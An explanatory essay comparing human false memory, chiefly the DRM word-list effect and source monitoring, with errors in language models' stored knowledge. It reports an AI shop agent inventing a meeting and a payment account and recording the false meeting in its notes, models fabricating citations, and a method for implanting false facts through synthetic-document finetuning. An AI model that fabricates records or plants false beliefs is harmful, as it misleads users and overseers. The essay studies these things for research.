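# Human false memory and errors in language models' stored knowledge: how far the comparison holds

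## Human false memory and the knowledge stored in a language model

A false memory is a person's report of remembering an event that never happened, or an item they never saw or heard. Psychologists have studied such reports in the laboratory since the 1930s, using folk tales, slides, videotapes and word lists. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, make an error that looks similar. They produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and present them as fact. Because people also assert false things confidently and in good faith, writers often compare the two errors, and some apply findings about human memory to models. Whether a given finding applies to models depends on what produces the effect in people and where in the model's workings the false content lies.

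### The Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure

Much of what psychologists know about false memory comes from one test, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure. People study a list of related words and then often "remember" a related word that was not on it. One list is table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest and stool. These words are all related to *chair*, which is not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure.

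James Deese published 36 lists of this kind in 1959, building each from a word's twelve most common associates. Some lists reliably led his subjects to recall the lure, and others did not. The lists differed in backward association, which is how often people who hear a list word such as *sewing* or *thimble* reply with the lure, *needle*. That frequency correlated at .87 with the rate of false recall. Hardly anyone followed up the report until Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, tested 36 undergraduates on six of the lists that had produced the most false recall.

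Roediger read the lists aloud, at about one word every second and a half. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Any other wrong word turned up on only 14% of lists, so wild guessing does not explain the result. The lure also tended to come late in what a student wrote, falling in the last fifth 63% of the time and in the first fifth only 2% of the time.

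A recognition test followed, in which the students rated 42 words from 1 (sure the word was new) to 4 (sure it was old).

| Type of word | Rated old (3 or 4) | Sure it was old (4) | Sure it was new (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related, not on the list | 21% | near 0 | 44% |
| Unrelated, not on the list | 2% | near 0 | 80% |

The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of absent words that people accept as old, was 2% for unrelated words and 84% for the lures. One weakness was that the students had recalled the lists before the recognition test, and a student who has just written *chair* may well recognise it afterwards. The second experiment therefore used 24 lists of fifteen words and had subjects recall only some of them before the recognition test. False recall rose to 55%, and subjects accepted the lures about as often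 as the words they had studied. Recalling a list made people more likely to remember both its words and its lure later. These percentages depend on the lists as well as the people. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found large differences in how often they produced the error, although all of them had been designed to produce it.

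Subjects in the second experiment also had to say whether they "remembered" or "knew" each word they recognised. Remembering meant reliving the experience of hearing the word, perhaps with its neighbours on the list or a thought it had prompted, while knowing meant being confident of the word without any such experience. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), reviewing the literature in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, report that people tend to say they remember the lure rather than merely know it, and will confidently attribute it to a particular source. Warning people about the effect beforehand reduces it but does not eliminate it. Four or five related words are enough to produce it, and in most studies it lasts for weeks or months.

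Researchers still disagree about why it happens. According to the activation-monitoring account, each list word activates its associates, so *chair* becomes more accessible as the list goes on. The error occurs when a person mistakenly attributes that activation to the list. This is a failure of source monitoring, or deciding where a remembered item came from. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both a verbatim trace, which fades fast, and the gist, which lasts and which the lure fits perfectly. Global matching models treat each word as a bundle of features and add up the overlap between a test word and everything in memory. They account well for false memories of nonsense words and abstract pictures, for which a person has no existing associations to activate. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of these theories readily explains all the results.

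Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, distinguish three processes that a lure may trigger. In false recollection, the lure brings back details that falsely tie it to the list. In false familiarity, it only feels familiar. In recollection rejection, it prompts a memory good enough to rule it out, as when someone recalls a run of words about sleep and also recalls that *sleep* was not among them. To estimate the three, they plot how often people accept lures against how often they accept new words, at each level of confidence. The left end of the curve gives false recollection, the right end gives recollection rejection, and the bend between them reflects familiarity.

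All of these accounts attribute the error to resemblance between words, and all of them start with a person trying to remember a list they heard. The role of resemblance explains much of the appeal of the comparison with language models. *Cat* and *dog* are associates partly because they appear in the same contexts, and language models learn from regularities of that kind.

### How a model comes to state facts

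A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and that the model learns to rank which token most probably follows a given sequence. The model assigns each token x_t in a document a probability P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), given all the tokens before it. Training changes the weights to reduce the sum of −log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole collection of documents. Less probable tokens add more to this sum. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

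No term in that sum refers to facts, but a model learns to state them because doing so helps it predict text. Suppose thousands of documents continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and a few dozen continue it with "Sydney". Each occurrence adjusts the weights to make its own continuation slightly more likely, so "Canberra" ends up more likely than "Sydney". Encyclopedias, travel guides and school quizzes all adjust the same weights, as do sentences about the capitals of other countries. The result is a disposition to continue certain texts in certain ways, spread over weights that also serve many other purposes.

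Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to make it more useful and accurate. After that they fix the weights, and ordinary conversations don't change them. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often at random from among the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state in this way without being given the information in the prompt.

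Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has used this picture to answer critics who think that models paste together passages from the web. He says the models are "not storing any text", only weights. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, where he disputes Hinton's wider argument. Hinton is broadly right about the mechanism, although models can reproduce some widely copied passages word for word.

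The same picture explains why we should expect falsehoods. A system that works by general patterns will do well on most questions and go wrong on content that fits those patterns badly. Pantsar and Fabry argue that the falsehoods are neither hardware faults nor bugs. Marcus, who disagrees with Hinton on most other points, also traces a model's true and false statements to a single process. In *Humans versus Machines*, he describes that process as statistical reconstruction of the words likely in a context, and holds that it would produce some errors even from perfect data.

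### Weights, context window and external memory

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and the pages they find become part of the text in front of the model. Anyone who says a model "remembers" something therefore has to specify whether the information is stored in its weights, in that text, or on the web.

The classic error in a language model's parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights, is the invented reference. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, reports that when GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered a set of radiology questions, only 13.7% of the references it gave were both authentic and relevant. The model had probably learned what a medical reference looks like far better than which references exist. That model is long obsolete, but the error persists. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* reproduces a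 running count of court filings with hallucinated content, which had reached 1,633 by mid-June 2026.

The context window is the text that a model can read while it answers, including the prompt and the model's own earlier replies. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, used Anthropic's model Claude to format legal citations, and Claude introduced errors that came to light in court. Such a request normally includes the citation. If this one did, the correct text was in the context window, and Claude failed to reproduce it. Researchers call output that contradicts the supplied source an intrinsic hallucination. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) extends the term to output that contradicts the training data. The broader definition is unhelpful here because it doesn't distinguish errors in using the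 context window from errors in the knowledge a model stores from training.

External memory consists of notes or records outside the weights that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) writes, retrieves and rewrites. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small office shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in 2025. The agent had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in the context window. On 31 March it reported discussing restocking with "Sarah" at the partner company, but no such person worked there. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, at which it was supposedly told that it had been modified to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. A false note like this can remain after the exchange that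 produced it, and the agent may later read it as a record.

The weights produce all of these errors, in that they compute every token. The errors differ in where the false content is stored afterwards, which determines whether removing it would take further training, a corrected prompt, or deleting a note. Sometimes it is unclear which store an error came from. For a while, the shop agent told customers to send payment to an account that did not exist. Someone who read only those messages could not tell whether the agent invented the account anew each time, copied it from an earlier message, or looked it up in its notes.

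### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The term "hallucination" was used in computer vision before it was applied to language models, and people with clinical training soon objected to it. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with invented content, without intent to deceive. Patients confabulate in dementia, after strokes and brain injuries, and in Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome. The journalist Benj Edwards argued for the same word in *Ars Technica* in 2023, because ChatGPT fills blanks in its data with plausible words. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word carries less stigma for people with mental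 illness, and that healthy people also confabulate when they retell a story.

"Confabulation" describes the output better than it explains the cause, because writers use the word for different kinds of error. Smith and colleagues suggest that models confabulate because their output is probabilistic and varies from one run to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the term for errors that persist through changes to the prompt, random seed and sampling settings, and takes this persistence as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. It calls errors that a model makes despite having the information "semantic illusions". Asking again might therefore correct a confabulation in Smith and colleagues' sense, but the later definition excludes any error that can be corrected that way. The later definition is testable. It also shows that "filling a gap" is the wrong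 description for some false answers, since the model may have the knowledge and still answer wrongly.

Sui and colleagues go furthest in trying to measure the resemblance to people. They scored responses from three collections of dialogue for "narrativity", the probability, according to a trained classifier, that a text is a story. Hallucinated responses had higher averages in all three. They interpret this as a sign that models share a human habit of making sense of things through stories. The results are weak support for a claim about models, because people wrote the responses in the collection with the widest gap (0.62 for hallucinated responses against 0.52 for truthful ones) and some of those in the second. In the third, where ChatGPT produced all the hallucinated responses, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

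Hinton has made the boldest version of the comparison, saying that confabulations are exactly what people do, all the time. He argues that if people make such errors and still understand things, the errors do not prove that models understand nothing. Marcus replies that similar errors can have different causes. In his view, people lie, misremember or fail to think, and models do none of these in the human sense. This is a fair point, but a difference in underlying process does not settle which effects people and models have in common. Marcus also says that models cannot check their own work, which is much less true now that agents have search tools.

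Pantsar and Fabry make the most systematic case against applying "hallucination" and "confabulation" to chatbots. They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps when it maps something we understand well onto something we understand less well. They argue that "hallucination" fails because researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are, because chatbots have no conscious perception, and because writing a sentence is a kind of action while hallucinating is a kind of perceiving. They argue that the meaning of "confabulation" is also unclear, then consider a narrower sense that might make the term suitable. Sarah Robins, a philosopher of memory, defines mnemonic confabulation as seeming to remember an event when the apparent memory has no relation to anything in one's past. Pantsar and Fabry answer that a chatbot has no personal past to remember, and that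 people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves to others, which chatbots give no evidence of doing. The argument against "confabulation" comes from the 2024 preprint. The abstract of the version that the journal *Synthese* published in 2026 names only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as the metaphors they reject.

On Robins's definition, the DRM error is not a confabulation even in people, which matters to anyone who hopes to apply DRM results to models by calling the models' errors confabulations. A student who "remembers" *chair* did hear a list, and Deese's correlation of .87 is evidence that the lure's relation to that list is not coincidental. The shop agent's meeting with security comes closer to confabulation, since the agent had a history that didn't include the meeting, but the false record was in its notes and not in its weights.

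The third candidate, "bullshit", comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* presents the argument that ChatGPT bullshits even when its statements are true, because it never tries to represent the world. According to *Hallucinating with AI*, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that the term is as anthropomorphic as the words it would replace. The term also doesn't describe how a model stores knowledge, so it doesn't help relate the model's errors to memory research.

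Some critics would rather drop the human vocabulary. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that "hallucination" hides the mechanism, next-token prediction, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a measurement by Ibrahim and Cheng that found anthropomorphic language growing more common in research abstracts. The warning is sound, but the aptness of a metaphor doesn't determine whether a prediction made alongside it is correct. We have to work out piece by piece what a finding about human memory implies for a model, and the DRM experiments make the pieces easy to separate.

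| Part of a human false memory | What happens in the DRM procedure | Question about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A person hears a particular list on a particular occasion | Does the human effect depend on such an occasion, and did the model have one? |
| Trace | The list leaves something in memory: words, gist or activated associations | Which store holds the false content: the weights, the context window or external memory? |
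| Source judgement | The person attributes the lure to the list | Can the model recover where an item came from? |
| Recall | The person writes down the lure, and later remembers it more readily | Does producing an answer change what any of the stores holds? |
| Confidence | The person is sure that the lure was on the list | What does the model's confidence signal measure? |

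## Check whether the human effect depends on a remembered event

A student who wrongly marks *chair* as old in a DRM experiment knows what the word means and is right that it goes with *table* and *legs*. The student's only mistake is believing that the experimenter read it aloud a few minutes ago. Psychologists use the term "encoding episode" for the occasion on which a person takes something in. A DRM error is a mistake about whether a word was part of one particular encoding episode, the presentation of the study list.

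Most questions about a model's parametric knowledge have no such episode behind them. Take Marie Curie's birth year, 1867, which a model learns from many documents, as it learns the capital of Australia. In the simplest kind of training, a program computes a correction g_t from the batch of text at step t and subtracts a small multiple η of it from the weights. After T steps the weights are

θ_T = θ_0 − η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

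where θ_0 stands for the values at the start. The developers keep θ_T, which no more lists the separate corrections than a bank balance lists the deposits behind it. Training did consist of events, one per step. But no single step taught the model Curie's birth year, so nobody can name the occasion on which it learned the fact. Even researchers who set out to implant one false fact need thousands of documents to do it.

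Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, discusses critics who point out that several past experiences can also shape a single human memory trace, so the contrast with a language model's weights is partly one of degree. The contrast is still sharp in the DRM procedure, because the experimenter has the list, the subject heard it once, and the test question refers to it.

The closest question about a model's weights is whether a particular passage was in the training data. That question has a right answer, and a search can answer it where developers have published the data. But a yes would mean something different from a yes about a remembered event, since a model may know Curie's birth year even if a given page that mentions it was never in the training data.

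### Was this text in the training data?

Computer scientists call this task membership inference, and they study it mainly because a reliable test would expose private or copyrighted training text. A test computes a score s(x; M) for a text x and a model M, and classifies the text as training data if the score reaches a threshold λ. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the text, since training on a text raises that probability.

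Varying λ gives a curve of the share of training texts accepted against the share of unseen texts accepted, much like the curve Parks and colleagues draw for lures. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The ratings from Roediger and McDermott's first experiment give an AUC of about 0.96 for list words against unrelated words, and about 0.58 for list words against critical lures.

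Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *CheckMIABench* (2026) that much of the apparent success of early tests on language models had nothing to do with the models. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, learned how Wikipedia's vocabulary had changed and correctly identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly accepting 5% of the newer ones.

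Wang and colleagues removed this clue by comparing text that a model had already processed with text it would process later in training. Developers shuffle the text before training, so the two sets are alike on average. The researchers used copies of the Pythia models saved at step 97,000 of 143,000. None of the six methods they tried had an AUC significantly above chance on any Pythia model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

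In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched seen and unseen texts for vocabulary, and for quality and date where they could, then tried 18 methods of telling them apart. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of these, which is one of the oldest methods, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. The two methods that prompt the model instead of reading its token probabilities both averaged 0.49, no better than guessing. The better methods averaged 0.86 on curated mathematics problems, against 0.59 on everything else, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain the gap.

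Weak tests could explain these results. To address that possibility, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models on random halves of a text collection, so that some had processed a given text and others had not, then checked which group the target model resembled on that text. With one pass through an amount of text matched to the model's size, as in typical training runs, the highest AUC was 0.699, and a model with about a billion parameters gave 0.553. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 after one pass through a smaller collection. Over ten passes through the full amount, the AUC for another model of that size rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

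After one pass, the test was also unreliable on individual texts. For many of them its answer was nearly random, and a different random seed could reverse it. Detecting that a text was in the training data also doesn't show that the model can recite it. Of the 1,000 texts that the test marked most confidently as training texts, 713 were, but Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of those 713 from the model with meaningful probability.

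*Excess Separability* (2026) credits Duan and colleagues with the usual explanation for such weak results, which is that the training collection is enormous, the model goes through it about once, and near-duplicates make seen and unseen texts hard to tell apart. Near-duplicates also produce the closest thing in this literature to a DRM lure. For *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 news stories that circulate in slightly different versions. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B on other versions of a story while leaving out the exact text under test. With a threshold meant to accept 1% of unseen texts, the test accepted 99.70% of these omitted texts. It was then no more likely to accept a text in the training data than one outside it.

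The overall false-alarm rate depends on what share of unseen texts have a near-duplicate in the training data. If that share is π, the rate is (1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%, which is about 11% when π is 10%.

The resemblance to the DRM effect has limits. *Chair* misleads people because of its meaning, whereas the news stories misled the test mostly through their wording. Paraphrases with the same meaning but different words produced only 10% false alarms, at a threshold meant to allow 5%, although meaning mattered more under heavier finetuning. The false alarms also came from an outside test of the model's probabilities, not from reports of recognition by the model. Finally, the exact text does leave a detectable trace. In a parallel experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia passages, a test calibrated for the presence of near-duplicates detected almost perfectly whether the finetuning data also included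 the exact passage.

A model's internal state can partly reveal whether it was trained on something. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, finetuned a model of about 600 million parameters on made-up biographies until it answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. A classifier then used the model's internal state at the end of each question to judge whether the relevant biographies had been in the finetuning data. It was right 67–69% of the time overall, but only about half the time when a question combined biographies from inside and outside the data. The model recalled the answers far more reliably than the classifier could identify whether they came from the finetuning data.

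### Misremembering and confabulation

Philosophers of memory separate errors that draw on a past event from errors that do not. Robins (2016), in *Misremembering*, uses the DRM effect as the central example of an error that relies on successful retention. A student who reports *chair* has remembered the theme of the list but got the word wrong. Her example of confabulation, which draws on no such event, is the "lost in the mall" type of experiment, in which psychologists lead people to remember childhood events that never happened.

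Her distinction draws on the causal theory of memory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, illustrate the theory with a dinner. A person can recall the dinner because they experienced it and a memory trace connects that experience to the later recollection. Without the trace, the person might still describe the dinner correctly, but they would not be remembering it.

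Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, objects that retention and accuracy are not enough to distinguish all the cases. Suppose someone describes an event accurately without having retained anything from it. They may have read about it in an old diary and mistaken the entry for a memory, which philosophers call relearning. Or they may have made the story up and happened to be right. Robins's scheme puts both in the same category.

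Michaelian also doubts that retained information is what separates misremembering from confabulation. A patient known as SD, who had severe head trauma, said that he had won a running race the day before and received a piece of meat, which someone put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race, so his story drew on real memories, but an unreliable process combined them. Michaelian therefore defines confabulation as the product of an unreliable process, and misremembering as an error made by a reliable one. He concedes that misremembering may always involve retained information, because it is otherwise hard to explain why the lure fits the theme of the list. Sven Bernecker defends the causal account against him in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*.

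Both definitions need adjustment before they apply to models. *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure* (Baysan, 2018) describes how Robins sorts memory states by three conditions: the target event exists, the representation matches it, and an appropriate causal connection links them. Baysan disputes her claim that a state that fails all three must be confabulation. A model never experienced Curie's birth, so even a correct date from its weights lacks the required link to an experienced event. The distinction is useful for models only if we replace "information retained from the event" with "information that the weights retain from documents about this subject".

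| Do the weights retain information about the subject? | Is the answer accurate? | Closest human category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Successful remembering | The model gives 1867 for Curie |
| Yes | No | Misremembering | The model gives 1859, her husband Pierre's birth year |
| No | No | Confabulation | The model writes a life story for a person who does not exist |
| No | Yes | Confabulation that happens to be true | The model guesses an obscure person's nationality from the surname |

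With this substitution, the wrong date for Curie looks like misremembering. The model has plenty of information about her, which probably helped to produce the error, as the theme of a DRM list helps to produce the lure. Asking in another way might bring out the right year, whereas the model has no stored facts about the invented person. The invented biography may still have a recognisable origin, since the model will tend to give a Norwegian birthplace to someone with a Norwegian-sounding name, but the pieces come from documents about other people. In that respect it resembles SD's story about the race.

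As the last row of the table shows, scoring models by accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a retained fact. The model's counterpart to relearning is taking information from the context window. A model that repeats a wrong date from its prompt is like a person who trusts an inaccurate diary, and we can infer little about its weights from the error.

Michaelian's criterion classifies the invented biography less clearly, because reliability depends on how broadly one describes the process. A good model is mostly reliable at answering questions about people, which would make the biography a case of misremembering. But writing a life story for a name that appears nowhere in the training data almost never produces a true one, which would make the biography confabulation. The narrower description is better if the model processes known and unknown names differently, and there is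 evidence that models do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a model tells the two apart. It treats the result as an example of separate circuits that handle questions about what the model knows and can work without the model examining its own activity.

### Evidence that weights keep a trace of training order

A signal that a name is familiar holds much less information than a record of when the name appeared. The best evidence that models also hold information about timing comes from *Fresh in Memory*, by Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025). They took 16,000 famous people from a database and gave each a new name that the model could not have learned in pretraining, such as the random string "sjdhf" or, in another version, "prickly cyan mouse". They divided the names into six groups and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B,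 a small model from Meta, on questions and answers about one group at a time, with five passes through each.

Next they asked the model a type of question that was not in the finetuning data, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each group, and the six averages fell almost on a straight line in activation space, in the order of training. The direction of the line was nearly the same in four separate finetuning runs with different names.

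The averages could line up even if individual names overlapped too much to tell apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations for 80% of the names from two groups and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished names in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy for the random strings and about 80% for the more natural names. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring groups, especially early ones.

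The researchers also took a model that had gone through only two stages and finetuned it further to answer "A" or "B" when asked which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names that were not in this extra finetuning. Nobody has yet shown that a model can report the stage without such finetuning.

The probes scored above the 50% expected if weights held no information about training order. They stayed at 50% when the researchers mixed all six groups from the start. The experiment therefore shows that weights can keep some information about when training took place, but two further tests suggest that they don't keep a record of events.

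In the re-exposure test, the researchers added a seventh stage that repeated one of the first six groups. The repeated group moved to the most recent end of the measured direction, which kept no trace of its earlier position. Sometimes other groups moved with it and their order reversed. The direction therefore cannot measure time since first exposure. By contrast, a person who met a colleague years ago and again yesterday can usually remember both meetings.

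The other test varied the amount of training. Training on a group of names fifteen times instead of five moved the group's average further towards the recent end, as if the model had been trained on those names later. Names the model had never been trained on were at the opposite end. Because the scale runs from "never" to "recently or often", it looks more like a measure of how familiar a name is than of when the model was trained on it.

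Recency does not fully explain the effect either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, so that every group was equally recent. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell to about 63%, and to about 60% with the natural names, but stayed above the 50% expected by chance. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with a simple recency account. They also doubt that the average time of all exposures would explain it, since accuracy levelled off after the first few passes. At most points in the text, the effect remained after the groups were matched on measures of the model's confidence and the size of its activations, and it is still unclear what the direction measures.

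The experiment closest to the DRM question had the weakest result. The researchers put every name in both stages, but with different questions, and tested whether a probe could identify which stage had contained a particular question. Accuracy was only about 60%, and mixed training removed the signal completely. In this model, the lasting trace was of a group of names, while the trace of an individual training item was faint and short-lived.

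The results come from finetuning models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, on artificial data in which each name usually belonged to one stage. Real facts about Curie, by contrast, are scattered throughout pretraining. The agreement between separate runs suggests that the direction may have existed before finetuning, but the researchers did not test whether it orders anything from pretraining. Hayes and colleagues provide some support from models trained from scratch, finding that text from late in training was easier to detect than text from early on. However, that result also concerns recency, and their tests often could not identify an individual text.

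### Which human findings need an encoding episode

A reader can start by restating the finding about human memory without mentioning any occasion on which the person learned the item. If the restatement still makes a claim that could be false, the finding may apply to the knowledge stored in a model's weights, and the other checks are worth doing. If it no longer makes such a claim, the finding depends on the learning event and can't be used to predict anything about the weights unless someone identifies a counterpart to that event for the model.

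| Human finding | What remains without the occasion |
|---|---|
| People accept a critical lure as a word from the list | Nothing: without the list, accepting *chair* is not an error |
| People say they "remember" hearing the lure instead of merely "knowing" it | Nothing: remembering here means reliving an experience |
| People come to remember a childhood event that never happened | Nothing about memory, only a false belief about the past |
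| *Table* and *legs* bring *chair* to mind | The whole claim: the association does not depend on where a person learned it |
| People recall recent items better than older ones | A claim about order of exposure, which finetuning in known stages can test |

The rule applies to each store separately. A word list in a prompt is in the context window, so anyone can check whether a particular word was on it. External memory can also record events. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that use a history of events as episodic memory, which holds particular experiences, and separate sources of knowledge as semantic memory, which holds general facts. If such an agent reports a meeting that is not in its history, it has made an error about an episode, which can be compared with human false memories. When a model gives the wrong birth year for Curie from its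 weights alone, the closer comparison is with a person who has the year wrong and doesn't know where they learned it.

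## Check whether the source of a fact can be recovered

Human memories probably don't come with labels that name their source, though they are often described that way. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the source-monitoring framework, in which people usually infer where a memory came from by examining its content. A person's memory often holds enough detail to support this inference, but a model's weights, which also lack source labels, rarely do.

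### How people infer a source

Remembering an event may bring back sights, sounds, a place, a mood or a train of thought. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that people compare these details with what they expect from each kind of source. Events that a person saw or heard tend to leave more sensory and spatial detail, while imagined events tend to leave more memory of the effort of imagining them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who recalls the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio. A memory with few details of any kind may seem like an inference or general knowledge.

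Most of these judgements are quick. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people take more care and may check one memory against another. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

Nobody supposes that people do sums when they judge a source, but writing the inference as odds makes its logic plain. If f stands for the details that come to mind, then

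P(heard | f) / P(imagined | f) = [P(f | heard) / P(f | imagined)] × [P(heard) / P(imagined)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better the details fit a heard word than an imagined one. The second compares how likely the two sources were before the details came to mind. Suppose a clear memory of a voice is four times as common for heard words as for imagined ones, and a person heard half of the words and imagined the rest. When the person clearly remembers a voice, the odds are four to one that the word was heard, so answering "heard" will be wrong one time in five even with sound reasoning. This is why the framework attributes correct and mistaken judgements to the same processes.

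The DRM error fits this account if students mistake their own thought of *chair* for a memory of the experimenter saying it. Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997) found in *Evaluating characteristics of false memories* that people remember less sound for the lure, on average, than for the words on the list, but the amounts overlap.

People can also name a source correctly when they remember little about it. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel, in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, found that a high proportion of correct source judgements were for items that subjects said they merely "knew". Sometimes people need no memory of the occasion. *Source memory for advertisements* describes a reader who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses are reliable only when people's expectations are accurate.

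*Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* proposes that people may tag an event as expected or surprising, and may recall the tag without the scene. But that tag would record only a feeling about the event, not who said something or where.

### What a model has to go on

Suppose someone asks a model where it learned that Marie Curie was born in 1867. The candidates include encyclopedias, school quizzes and biographies. The number 1867 fits all of them about equally well, so the first ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the answer depends almost entirely on the second. The model can guess that it learned the date from an encyclopedia, since dates of this kind usually appear there. The guess may well be right, but it is like the newspaper reader's guess, and it would be the same if the model had learned the date from a quiz. *To Memorize or to Retrieve*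 (2026) notes that knowledge stored implicitly in weights is hard to trace to its origin. Some finetuned models are an exception because they keep a faint trace of training order, but this would at best narrow down when the model learned something.

A model can still output many correct facts about sources, such as that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* and what the book argues, because many documents contain them. A person who knows the same facts may not remember where they learned them. Source monitoring means identifying where one learned a claim, which differs from knowing that the claim appears in a certain book.

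A model with neither kind of knowledge may invent a reference when a user asks for one. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements from 2023 and 2024 in which 86% and up to 91.4% of the references that models gave from their weights were hallucinated. Of the authentic references, 24–46% were misattributed. Many chatbots can now look references up instead.

### Implanting a false fact with synthetic documents

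To find out what training does with source information, researchers need to control where a fact comes from, which is easiest when they invent the fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true.

Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. In one such world, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, whereas real recipes usually call for 350°F. A language model then listed types of document that world might contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them. The researchers put a fixed marker in front of each document, mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web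 pages, and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens per false fact.

They repeated this for 24 claims, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The finetuned models repeated the false claims and also used them when writing code or making rough estimates, although finetuning instilled the most absurd claims less firmly.

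Slocum and colleagues tried training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the false belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. When they repeated fewer documents to keep the amount of training the same, the more plausible claims took hold just as well, but belief in one absurd claim fell from 80% to 50% with 2,000 documents. So even a deliberately planted fact has thousands of sources, and there would be no single right answer if the model were asked to name its source.

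The documents also credited the claims to people and institutions, and Slocum and colleagues tested whether it mattered which ones. They had Claude rewrite the final set of documents in several ways while changing as little else as possible. One version named famous, credible people and institutions, another named believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. Belief in the false claims was the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents more. The test it affected most uses highly technical text, so the result may have little to do with authority. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly than on whom they credited.

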